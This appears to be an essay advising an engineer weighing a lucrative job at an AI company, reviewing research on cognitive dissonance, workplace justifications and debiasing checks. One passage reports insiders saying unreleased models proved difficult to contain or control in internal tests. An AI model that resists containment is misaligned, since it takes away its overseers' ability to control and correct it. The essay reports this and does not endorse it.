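| If she refuses, she gains | She may too readily believe that |
|---|---|
| Clean hands | the post would stay empty without her |
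| Standing among critics of the companies | their safety work is only for show |
| No risk of failing at a harder job | she would have had no influence there |

People tend to leave the second table out, because refusing looks like a sacrifice. But someone who has just turned down $420,000 a year wants to think the refusal achieved something, and it achieved more if the company can't find anybody else. The friend who recoiled from the engineer's offer may have an interest too. If he has criticised AI companies in public for years, it would embarrass him to admit that one of them needs careful people.

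The engineer's gains on one side don't cancel those on the other and make her neutral, because they affect different beliefs. She could easily be too optimistic about the company's safety tests and too pessimistic about her own influence. Gains on the same side can also conflict. Wanting the money gives her a reason to hope she is easy to replace, but her pride makes her want to be one of the few people who can do the work. If she tells her parents that the company chose her out of four hundred applicants and tells her worried friends that anyone could do the job, at least one of those accounts needs checking.

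She would keep some of these gains whichever answer she chose. She would see her friends at weekends whether or not she joined, and she could find interesting problems elsewhere. She should concentrate on the gains that depend on her answer, and write beside each one a question she has avoided asking. She might write "Has the company ever released a model before finishing its tests?" beside the equity, and "Have I ever talked to anyone who joined such a company and managed to delay a release?" beside her standing among critics.

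## Expect your beliefs to change after joining

Suppose the engineer takes the job and a year later thinks the AI race is less dangerous than she does today. She may have learned something reassuring. But she will also have spent the year speeding up the race, and many psychologists would expect cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against her beliefs, to push her towards that view whatever she had learned. However, some of the standard results on cognitive dissonance look weaker than they once did.

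### Why a small payment might change more minds

Leon Festinger published the theory in 1957. Two years later, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, applied it to a person who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. Her belief conflicts with what she said. Any reward or threat that led her to say it fits with what she said, because it explains why she did. They suggested that her total dissonance depends on

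D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what she said and C is the sum of everything that fits with it. She can reduce D by changing her private opinion to match her words. People should therefore change their minds most when they had barely enough reason to say what they said.

The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose the engineer's belief that the race is dangerous gives her a D of 4. If her reasons for taking the job add up to a C of 1, her dissonance is 4/5, or 0.8. If they add up to 12, it is 4/16, or 0.25. An extra $420,000 a year adds a lot to C, so on this theory she should feel less need to decide that the race is safe, because she knows she took the job partly for the money. A colleague who took a pay cut to join would be under more pressure to change his mind.

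The excuse that someone careless would otherwise have the engineer's job also adds to C. While she believes it, she can go on thinking that the race is dangerous, much as Sykes and Matza's delinquents go on accepting the laws they break. If a friend then convinces her that the runner-up is careful, C shrinks, and she faces more pressure to change her mind about the race.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction about pay on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools and another half hour giving square pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next student, a woman who was secretly working for him, that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Students who hadn't talked to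 the woman gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had praised the tasks for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had done it for $1 gave +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know how much each student had earned found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more persuasive than the $1 students. This makes it less likely that the $1 students persuaded themselves by trying harder to sound convincing.

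A more serious problem is which students the researchers left out. They excluded seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, leaving twenty in each. Four of the seven had turned down the money, told the woman that the tasks were boring, or asked for her phone number so that they could explain. These may have been the students who disliked the tasks most. If so, leaving them out would have raised the $1 group's average rating of the tasks.

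### What 39 laboratories found

Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. A 1967 experiment, *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, had found that smaller payments changed attitudes more when people felt free to refuse, but larger payments changed them more when people felt less free. According to the theory, someone who could have refused has to account for not refusing, while someone following instructions can blame the researcher.

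*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, making it the largest study of cognitive dissonance so far. At most universities, the researchers told one group of students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. They asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with raising fees, and most had answered the same question at least a week earlier. After exclusions, ratings from 3,822 students remained.

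| What students did | Agreement afterwards | Change since the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for higher fees, on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Being free to refuse made no significant difference, although the students who had this freedom did feel freer. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model found a very large effect, but it had only ten people in each group.

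Arguing for higher fees did make students less opposed to them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. Dissonance could explain this, since the students who argued against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and conflicted. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students tended to end up the most opposed to higher fees, which is the reverse of what a simple version of dissonance theory predicts. They may have been the most opposed from the start. Another explanation is that students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which needn't involve discomfort.

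Critics objected that the students who had received instructions may have felt dissonance too, because they rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that the comparison groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments. None averaged more than 70 people per condition, and many averaged about ten. They agree that they haven't disproved the theory, because they tested only one kind of experiment.

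So the engineer has little reason to think that people's beliefs drift only if they chose their work freely. The beliefs of a colleague whose manager assigned him to training efficiency might drift just as far as hers. There is better evidence that arguing for something she disagrees with could bring her slightly closer to believing it.

### Liking the employer you chose

Dissonance theory also predicts that people will come to prefer whatever they choose. In the usual experiment, people rate or rank a set of things, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank them again. The one they chose tends to go up and the other tends to go down.

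The psychologist Victor Vroom did a similar study with real jobs in 1966. He asked business students to rate the employers that interested them most, before and after choosing one, and the chosen employer's rating rose relative to the others. Edward Lawler and colleagues reported a similar change in 1975 among accounting students choosing between firms.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. For example, a hundred students might hurriedly rate two companies 7 out of 10 each. Fifty of them really think company A deserves 8 and company B deserves 6, and the other fifty think the reverse. Each accepts an offer from the company they prefer. A week later they rate the companies more carefully, giving their own company 8 and the other 6. Their choices only showed which company they had preferred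 all along, but a researcher who saw the gap grow from zero to two points might conclude that choosing had changed their minds.

To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice. Before the second ranking, half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made that choice after the second ranking. Among people who chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose afterwards, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places, even though these people hadn't yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the change. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

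Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though part of it could be rescued. The result with the art prints doesn't depend on the proof. Other researchers have since redesigned the experiment to avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these redesigned studies, with 2,191 participants in total, and found that choosing changed preferences by 0.4 of a standard deviation.

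Making a choice may change your preferences only if the choice is difficult. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better. People who had chosen a lottery because the alternative was plainly worse were later no more likely to pick it over a third lottery than people who had rejected the same lottery. The engineer's choice is difficult, so this result gives her little reassurance that her own preferences won't change.

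Vroom and Lawler's studies came decades before this criticism, so their students may already have preferred the chosen employer more than their first ratings suggested. Their later ratings are more informative. Both groups rated their employers lower after about a year at work than just after choosing them, so any tendency to like what they had chosen was evidently too weak to hide what they learned on the job. But people can be disappointed in an employer without worrying more about what it makes, so the engineer could come to dislike her manager and still become less worried about the race.

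The engineer may not notice the change. *Positive Illusions* (2005) describes two studies, each a year long, of graduating students looking for full-time jobs. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than the ones they had expressed along the way. If a friend asks the engineer whether the job has changed her views, she could sincerely say no and be wrong.

### Foremen, stewards and debaters

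In 1951 Seymour Lieberman surveyed the workers at an American home appliance factory. Over the next year or so, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (Lieberman, 1956) compared them with similar workers who had kept their old jobs. The new foremen had become more favourable to management and the new stewards more favourable to the union, though the stewards changed less.

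A recession then sent eight of the foremen back to the factory floor, and fourteen stewards returned to ordinary jobs. The former foremen largely went back to their old opinions, but the pattern was less clear among the former stewards.

Lieberman had asked about the men's opinions before their promotions, so he could rule out that the company had promoted people who already agreed with it. If the foremen had come to favour management because of what they learned about running a factory, we would expect them to keep that opinion after losing the job, but they returned to their old ones. Their opinions more likely followed their interests and the people they spent their days with. Still, eight men are very few, and some may have turned against management because it demoted them.

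People can also start to agree with a side soon after joining it. The organisers of international debating competitions assign speakers at random to argue for or against a motion. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found that while preparing for a debate, speakers came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their own side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. An earlier draft, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also reports that speakers became more willing to donate to causes that matched their side.

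The organisers assigned the sides at random, so the debaters can't have chosen a side they already agreed with. An engineer who speaks for her company at a recruiting fair, or defends it to her friends at dinner, is in a similar position. But she could be making the same case for years, whereas a debater may have to argue the opposite view in the next round.

### Four reasons why staff might agree with their employer

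Suppose an AI company's staff are less worried about AI than outsiders are. *Selection* could explain this if people who weren't worried were more likely to apply, get an offer and stay. *Learning* could explain it if the staff have seen reassuring evidence that outsiders haven't. *Social influence* could explain it if they picked up the views of the people around them, partly from how colleagues talk about the work. *Dissonance* could explain it if they changed their beliefs to fit their work.

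All four could be at work in the same person, but they differ in when her belief would change and whether it would last.

| Cause | When her belief would change | If she left the company |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It wouldn't, because she already held it | She would keep it |
| Learning | When she saw the evidence | She would keep it unless new evidence appeared |
| Social influence | As she spent time with colleagues | It would probably fade as she spent time with other people |
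| Dissonance | Once she had committed herself, perhaps before her first day | It might last, since she would still have done the work |

A survey that asks staff and outsiders for their estimates only once can't separate these causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and researchers elsewhere put it at 20%. To explain the 15-point gap, you would need to know what the staff thought before they applied, and how estimates changed among similar people who weren't hired. Suppose that the staff and the applicants who narrowly missed an offer all said 10% a year earlier, that those applicants now say 9%, and that the outsiders' estimate hasn't changed. Then ten points of the gap existed before anyone joined, one point would probably have appeared anyway, and joining accounts for the remaining four.

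The survey would also have to follow people who resign. If nine employees say 5% and a tenth says 55%, the average is 10%. When the tenth leaves, the average falls to 5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

To explain the four-point drop that came from joining, researchers could then show the near misses the internal test results that staff have seen. If their estimates also fell by about four points, learning would be enough to explain the drop. If the company assigned new staff to teams at random, researchers could also measure social influence by checking whether each person moved towards their team's average opinion.

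The best time to look for dissonance is between signing the contract and starting work. The engineer will have committed herself by then, but she won't have seen any internal results or spent much time with her colleagues. She can test for it by adding an entry to her dated record the night before her first day. If she has become less worried about the race since she signed, inside information can't be the reason. Dissonance still might not be the reason either, because the recruiter may have been sending her reassuring articles.

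### Insiders who became more worried

People's beliefs don't seem to drift only towards whatever suits their employer. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models.

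The report relies on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They are not a representative sample, and alarmed employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. We therefore can't infer from the report what share of the staff agree, or whether the average employee has become more or less worried since joining. But it gives good reason to think that some insiders have moved away from the view most convenient for their employer.

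The obvious reason employees might become more worried after joining is that they learn more. They can see how the unreleased models behave, and Mills's sources said that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. But social influence could also make employees more worried by moving them closer to the views of the companies' leaders, who express similar fears. Mills notes that Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by the chief executive, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

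So the engineer could become more worried about AI and still drift in a direction that suits the company. She could decide that the models are terrifying and that careful people must therefore keep building them. The more dangerous the models seem, the worse it would be to have a careless person in her job, so her growing fear could even strengthen her excuse for staying. Concluding that the company should stop training models would go against its interests much more than concluding only that its models are dangerous.

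In her record, she should therefore estimate the danger of the race separately from how much her own work adds to it. Suppose that over a year her estimate of the danger doubles and her estimate of her own contribution falls almost to zero. She may well have learned from internal tests that the models are more dangerous than she thought, but she can't have learned from those tests whether making training cheaper is harmless.

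## Recognize the justifications a workplace supplies

The engineer may have picked up from her colleagues the belief that her work is harmless. People who do contested work for years get used to defending it to relatives and strangers, and a newcomer can learn their answers within weeks. If everyone on her team gives the same defence, she may assume that each of them worked it out independently, even though most of them learned it the way she did.

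### Keeping one's self-respect in a despised job

In the 1950s the sociologist Everett Hughes began writing about *dirty work*, the tasks that a society wants done but looks down on people for doing. In a later essay he asked how ordinary Germans had lived with the concentration camps, and argued that respectable people often leave such work to others and avoid asking about it. Similarly, the friend who recoiled from the engineer's offer may well use the company's chatbot every day.

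In 1999 Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, who study organizations, took up the idea and asked why people in such occupations often think well of themselves. They described three ways a group of workers can protect its self-respect. In *reframing*, workers give the work a better meaning. The engineer's team might say that cheaper training will bring good medical advice to people who can't afford a doctor. In *recalibrating*, they change how much each part of the job counts. If the team spends two days a month helping with safety tests, it might describe those days as the real purpose of the job. In *refocusing*, they turn their attention to parts nobody objects to, such as the mathematics. Ashforth and Kreiner thought that stigma also draws workers together, which makes such beliefs easier to maintain.

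The claim that "someone worse would do it" reframes speeding up the race as keeping a careless person out. The plainer claim that someone else would do it can relieve guilt, but it gives people little to be proud of because it implies that they are easy to replace. We might therefore expect workplaces to rely more on other defences.

### Tobacco, opioids and arms

In a 2007 study, Ashforth, Kreiner and two colleagues interviewed 54 managers from 18 stigmatized occupations. The managers described giving their staff a way to see the work as worthwhile and surrounding them with sympathetic people. So managers sometimes deliberately give staff a justification for their work, but the interviews don't show whether the staff believed it.

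In 2009, Jenny White, Albert Bandura and Lisa Bero published an analysis of internal papers and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose workers breathe silica dust. They found nearly all of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement in each industry. "Someone else would do it" isn't one of those mechanisms, so the analysis couldn't show how often companies said it. Company documents also don't reliably show what employees told themselves.

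The American opioid trade offers a different defence. Ziegler and colleagues quote a spokeswoman for McKesson, the largest distributor of opioids in the United States from 2006 to 2012. She said that any suggestion that the company had influenced how many opioids people took reflected "a misunderstanding of our role as a distributor". She implied that the cause lay with somebody else, presumably the doctors who prescribed the pills. She did not argue that another distributor would have delivered the same pills, though that was probably true.

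British politicians have used the replacement argument openly. Tony Blair, as prime minister, argued in 2002 that Britain could shut down its defence industry, but somebody else would then supply the weapons. Boris Johnson went further in 2016, claiming that other suppliers would have fewer scruples. Blair could be right that others would supply the weapons even if Johnson was wrong about their scruples. To check Johnson's claim, we would need to know what Britain's scruples had changed, for example whether it had ever refused a shipment or attached a condition that another seller would have left out. If Britain sold the same weapons on the same terms as another seller would have, its scruples made no difference to the people those weapons were used against.

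An employee of an arms manufacturer could take this argument from the prime minister without thinking of it herself, but that doesn't mean arms workers use it. Politicians were defending a national policy, while an assembly-line worker may care more about her wages or the soldiers she thinks she is protecting.

### Who takes the job, and for how much

Some people need more persuading than others to do work they think is wrong. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber set up a small labour market in the laboratory that included morally questionable tasks. Employers paid more for those tasks, and the people least bothered by acting immorally were the most likely to do them. The researchers also found higher pay in real jobs that people consider immoral, though such jobs may differ in other ways that affect pay.

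If an industry mostly attracts people who don't mind the work, they will tell a newcomer that it is nothing to worry about, and she may think they learned this from experience.

It also bears on whether the replacement would be worse, but the answer depends on how the company hires. Suppose five equally good engineers would need an extra $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 a year to overcome their misgivings. A company with three posts can fill them by paying everyone an extra $100,000. If one of the three withdraws, the company has to offer an extra $200,000 to attract the fourth engineer. She is as good an engineer as the person she replaces and minds the work more, so she isn't "someone worse".

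But suppose the company has one post, still pays an extra $100,000, and has chosen an engineer who would not have taken the job for less. If she withdraws, two others would take it at the same pay, and both mind the work less than she does. So the engineer should find out whether the company turned away good candidates who would have accepted its terms. If it did, her replacement may well have fewer misgivings than she has. He may still be just as careful at work, since debts can also lead a person to accept a job for less.

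### What AI developers say

AI work doesn't fit neatly into research on stigma, because many outsiders envy the people who do it. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023, and describes their work as morally ambivalent, meaning there are reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. Developers in that position may need no excuse, because they aren't convinced they are doing anything wrong.

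Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their agency, capability or responsibility. Developers build systems from other people's components and then pass the systems on, so they may not know where the data came from or what customers will do with the product. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with Nike, which at first disavowed the sweatshops that made its shoes because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

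The ignorance can be real. The engineer couldn't know everything customers would do with her company's models, but she already knows her work would speed up the race.

For *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 64 AI developers and five executives, mostly in 2018 and 2019. About half of the developers mainly imagined a bright future, and they tended to leave moral questions to policymakers, ethicists or managers. One, who worked on models of proteins, said that if he let such questions influence him, "I might not be working in this field". About 30% of the developers mainly imagined harm, and they were more likely to feel responsible for preventing it.

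Hagtvedt and colleagues trace the two outlooks to different kinds of surprise. Developers felt wonder when a program did something clever that they hadn't asked for, as when a model meant to predict whether drugs would bind also sorted them into groups. They became worried when they saw their work in a wider setting. One developer of a healthcare robot changed his priorities after seeing fear in the eyes of the people testing it. The developers' daily work kept their attention on technical problems, which has much the same effect as refocusing. They weren't repeating an official position, because none of the organizations had established practices for dealing with the consequences of what they built.

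The reverse is also possible, since people who already worry about harm may be more likely to seek out users and critics. Either way, the engineer would spend nearly all her time on technical problems and would have to arrange contact with users and critics herself.

The replaceability claim is hard to find in the 57 interviews that Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) carried out with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. Participants most often attributed AI's harms to the data, and they consistently thought that other people or institutions should decide between competing goals. There were exceptions, including a man who had blocked his own company's project to automate a university's scholarship decisions. The closest thing to a replaceability claim came from a participant who predicted that people would keep building larger systems, "whether that's good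 or bad", and added that it wasn't for him to judge. He didn't say who would have his job if he left.

This is weak evidence that developers don't use the claim. Anthis and colleagues recruited people who had signed up for AI events on LinkedIn, including managers and a salesperson, and one author coded all the interviews. Hagtvedt and colleagues finished their interviews before ChatGPT existed. For the dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI systems, not about whether they should be building them. In general, the researchers asked more about responsibility for particular systems than about why people had taken their jobs.

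When Abdalla and colleagues asked students about applying to companies that worried them, the claim "if not me, someone worse" did come up. People may use it when deciding whether to join a company, then switch to "that's another department's job" once they work there. A study that followed the same people from application to employment could test this.

### What colleagues may discuss

Staff at frontier AI companies talk about the dangers of AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. All seven at frontier companies reported regular discussions at work about self-improving AI, and one said that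 the leaders raised the worries unprompted. A PhD student, by contrast, said that raising the subject in academic circles risked a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot".

Field and colleagues asked about forecasts, risks and regulation, so their interviews don't show whether an employee could as easily argue that the company should stop. Three other limits matter less, because they give little reason to doubt seven first-hand accounts of what people discuss at work. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and those who did may be unusually willing to talk about risk. One author coded the themes alone. The researchers also used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, and Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

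A company can welcome criticism of how it builds something and discourage criticism of whether it should. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) give the example of a satirical paper about a system that is fair, accountable and transparent and still turns old people into "high-nutrient slurry". They studied sixteen people in three company teams and one group of activists. Each team played a card game that matches a technology with something that could go wrong, such as autonomous food delivery with a plague of locusts. The researchers then asked the players how the game compared with their usual discussions. Power within the team and ideas about what was in "scope" affected which criticisms people were willing to raise.

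Sixteen people is a small sample, but the problem may be worse than the sample suggests. Many other teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to give access because their work was sensitive, so the teams that agreed were probably more open than most.

Sometimes people just aren't thinking about harm, even though nobody is suppressing criticism. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at one technology organization in 2023. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing, although the people in charge of it were there. One team filled in its assessment forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. In a later experiment with 29 practitioners, people who read surprising stories about the harm their own systems might do spent about ten times as long identifying harms as people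 who read ordinary stories. If a story is enough to get someone thinking about harm, she probably wasn't trying very hard to avoid the subject.

### Whether the work is tainted at all

Someone who likes working at an AI company could object that calling a job tainted assumes there is something wrong with it, and that research on dirty work is therefore biased toward the critics.

Moral taint depends on what outsiders think, and outsiders can be mistaken. In many places, nurses at abortion clinics face strong disapproval. A nurse who says that she helps women through a hard time is reframing her work in Ashforth and Kreiner's sense, and anyone who thinks abortion is permissible will also think she is telling the truth. So if the engineer notices her team reframing its work, she learns how its members cope with disapproval, but not whether they deserve it. People who campaign against AI companies,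 often for much lower pay, also remind one another why their work matters.

The objection is more serious when researchers call a defence an excuse instead of just describing it. *Excuses, excuses*, an article about the professional identity of AI developers, argues that the market makes developers central to the business but marginalizes them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. If that is right, a developer who says that nobody wants her moral opinion may be describing her job accurately, but she is making an excuse if she concludes that she doesn't need to have one.

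### Telling a shared argument from a shared defence

Members of a team may agree with an argument because they have all examined it and found it good, or because agreeing makes the job easier to live with. If the company lets the engineer spend a day with the team before she signs, she can try to tell which.

She could ask someone who joined in the past six months when he last questioned the team's reasons for doing this work, and what happened next. It is a good sign if a colleague showed him figures on how quickly the company fills its posts, and a bad sign if people laughed and told him he would understand in a year. She should check that he questioned whether to do the work, and not just how to do it safely, which everyone may be happy to discuss. If his colleagues were short with him because four other newcomers had already asked that month, they should at least be able to tell her how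 they answered the others.

She can also find out whether the argument has ever changed. Suppose the team says the company has to hurry because a careless rival is three months behind. If the rival falls nine months behind, the company can slow down, and the team should say so. If they say the company mustn't waste such a lead, the size of the gap probably wasn't their reason for hurrying. It is best to ask now how large a lead would be enough, because later they can always name a larger one. An argument that hasn't changed in years may still be a good one that events haven't tested.

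How colleagues talk about critics is often easier to observe. One former frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember arguments others made two and four years ago that turned out to be false. That answers the critics, and an outsider can check it by looking up the old predictions. A researcher still at such a company found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than many members of the public. Even if he was right, he was describing academics, not responding to anything they had said. Taken further, this becomes condemning the condemners. Critics do it too, for example when they dismiss whatever a company's staff say about progress because the company has to please its investors.

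The engineer could ask a future colleague for the best argument against the team's work and for his reply to it. She could then send the colleague's version of the argument to the friend who recoiled from her job offer and ask whether it is what he meant. If the friend says it isn't, the colleague has been answering a different objection.

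## Choose self-checks by the evidence for them

The engineer can question her own reasoning as well as her colleagues'. Asking herself "Am I biased?" is one of the weaker ways to do it, but researchers have tested some better ones.

### Why looking inward isn't enough

People tend to think that bias mostly affects others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how prone they and the average American were to various biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. People rated themselves as less prone. Researchers who repeated the study in 2021 found the same *bias blind spot*, with a gap of about one standard deviation. Unlike in the original study, participants also thought they had fewer ordinary failings than others, such as procrastination, so part of the blind spot may be self-flattery.

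Learning about a bias doesn't make people see it in themselves. In the same replication, 621 Americans rated their own personalities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Only 18% accepted that they had done so.

Agreeing with a rule isn't enough to make people follow it, either. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment, found that people judged a medical decision more harshly if it had turned out badly. Even those who said the outcome shouldn't count let it affect their judgement. The engineer may likewise be sure that her salary has no bearing on how careless the runner-up is and still let it influence her estimate.

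Warning people about bias has a mixed record. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, cite a review concluding that making police investigators aware of bias is not enough to reduce it. But *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that awareness training helped people give up beliefs based on false information. Practice may work better than a warning. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, Sellier et al. (2019) found that business students who had played one session of a training game did better on a case study that tempts people to look only for support for their first idea, even though nobody was reminding them about bias.

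But Axt and To (2024) point out in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* that people need feedback to learn from practice. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, and their rain forecasts are very accurate. On general knowledge questions, though, forecasters in one study were more overconfident than students. If the engineer accepts the offer, she will never learn who the company would have hired instead, so she can't get better at this judgement by practising it.

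She needs checks that don't depend on noticing her own bias. None of the experiments behind the checks below involved a career choice. "Tested directly" means researchers have tested the procedure itself on another kind of decision.

| Check | Support | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work before learning the pay | Tested directly, with money at stake | Before an offer |
| Argue the opposite case | Tested directly, mostly on other biases, with mixed results | While gathering evidence |
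| Ask people with no stake | By analogy | After making your own estimate |
| Write tripwires that someone else enforces | By analogy | Before accepting |
| Apply the argument to an industry you condemn | By a weak analogy | At any time |
| Imagine the offer at lower pay | Only plausible | After an offer |

### Judge the work before you learn the pay

When the recruiter first called, the engineer could have asked him to describe the work, the team and the other candidates without mentioning the pay. She could then have written down how harmful she thought the work was and how easily the company could replace her, before asking what the job paid.

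The best evidence for this check comes from *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), in which people advised a client on which of two products to choose. Product A pays the client $2 with a 60% chance, so it is worth $1.20 on average. Product B pays $2 with either an 80% or a 40% chance, and the two are equally likely. The adviser sees the result of one draw from B. If it pays nothing, the probability that B is the 80% version falls from 50% to 25%, and B is worth 0.25 × $1.60 + 0.75 × $0.80 = $1.00. An adviser who gets a 15-cent commission for recommending B must then choose between that commission and an average of 20 cents for the client.

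When there was a conflict like this, 79% of the advisers who learned about their commission before seeing the draw recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. All of them knew about the commission before they gave advice, so only the order differed. Advisers who saw both at once behaved much like those who saw the commission first, which is a reason not to rely on an offer letter that describes the job and the salary on the same page.

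Uri Gneezy and colleagues, including Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, had found a similar effect in *Bribing the Self* (2020), so this isn't independent confirmation. The effect of order didn't change significantly when Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes up to a hundredfold. But only 110 people took part at the highest stakes, and their commission was still only about $15.

In a larger experiment, advisers could choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When it cost five cents to see the draw first, 30% paid, and 41% paid when the charge was for seeing the commission first. The researchers overrode some choices at random. Even among advisers who had asked to see the draw first, those shown the commission first were 9 percentage points more likely to give self-serving advice than those who got their choice.

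The check has two weaknesses. First, most advisers who saw the draw first still recommended the product that paid them. Second, advisers didn't know which product the commission would favour until they saw it, but the engineer already knows that accepting pays more than refusing, so the recruiter could hide only how much more by leaving out the salary. The check works better for someone with offers from two AI companies. She can ask a friend to open both letters and cover the salaries, so that she decides which job would do more harm before she learns which pays more.

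If her estimates change after she hears the salary, and she has learned nothing else about the job, the salary has biased them. Unchanged estimates don't rule out bias, because she may have guessed the salary beforehand. The engineer already knows the salary for this offer, so it is too late to use the check here. She can still use it later, for example by asking her manager to explain a new project before he mentions the bonus.

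### Argue the opposite case

The engineer believes that the company would fill the post with someone worse. She should write down two or three reasons why it might not. Trying to list many more may backfire, because if she struggles to think of a tenth, she may conclude that the case against her belief is weak. She should also ask of each piece of evidence whether she would have found it as convincing if it had pointed the other way.

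In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in two experiments, one on how people assess evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In other research that Axt and To review, people became less overconfident about their answers to trivia questions after listing reasons they might be wrong.

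Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative outcome has a similar effect to explaining the exact opposite. Axt and To report that it worked only when people found the alternative believable. So besides the possibility that the post stays empty, the engineer should consider that the company might divide the work among its current staff or hire someone more careful than she is.

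Later results are less encouraging. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on people who had already seen a high score, which was likely to make their ratings of a supplier too high. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but did not significantly change some of their other ratings.

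Lenz and colleagues gave 293 current and future German police officers a real case in which Dutch courts had convicted an innocent man of murdering a child. The officers first read evidence that made him look guilty. They then learned that he would have had at most seven minutes in the park to find two children, attack them and escape. Some officers listed how the new evidence supported their earlier answer, and others listed how it contradicted it. Both groups rated the man about equally likely to be guilty, but officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to propose investigative steps that could prove a theory wrong.

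There may not have been much bias to remove. In a pilot study, people who had read only the incriminating evidence rated the suspect's guilt at 51 out of 100 on average, not reliably higher than the 41 they gave an unknown attacker. Lenz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which looking for evidence against one's theory reduced bias but listing alternatives did not, a result that fits poorly with Hirt and Markman's proposal.

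The engineer should therefore use this check mainly to decide what to find out next, and shouldn't expect it to change her mind by itself. If she writes that the company might divide the work among its staff, she can ask the recruiter what happened the last time somebody left the team. The check has failed if she fills a page with objections but has nothing to ask anyone, or if she could answer every objection before she wrote it down.

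### Ask people with no stake

The engineer can ask three people to estimate p (the chance that the runner-up would get the post if she declined), H_s (the harm he would do in it) and F_s (the harm he would do elsewhere). They should know something about hiring in the field and have nothing to gain from her answer. That rules out her partner, who would share the salary, and any friend who has publicly criticised AI companies.

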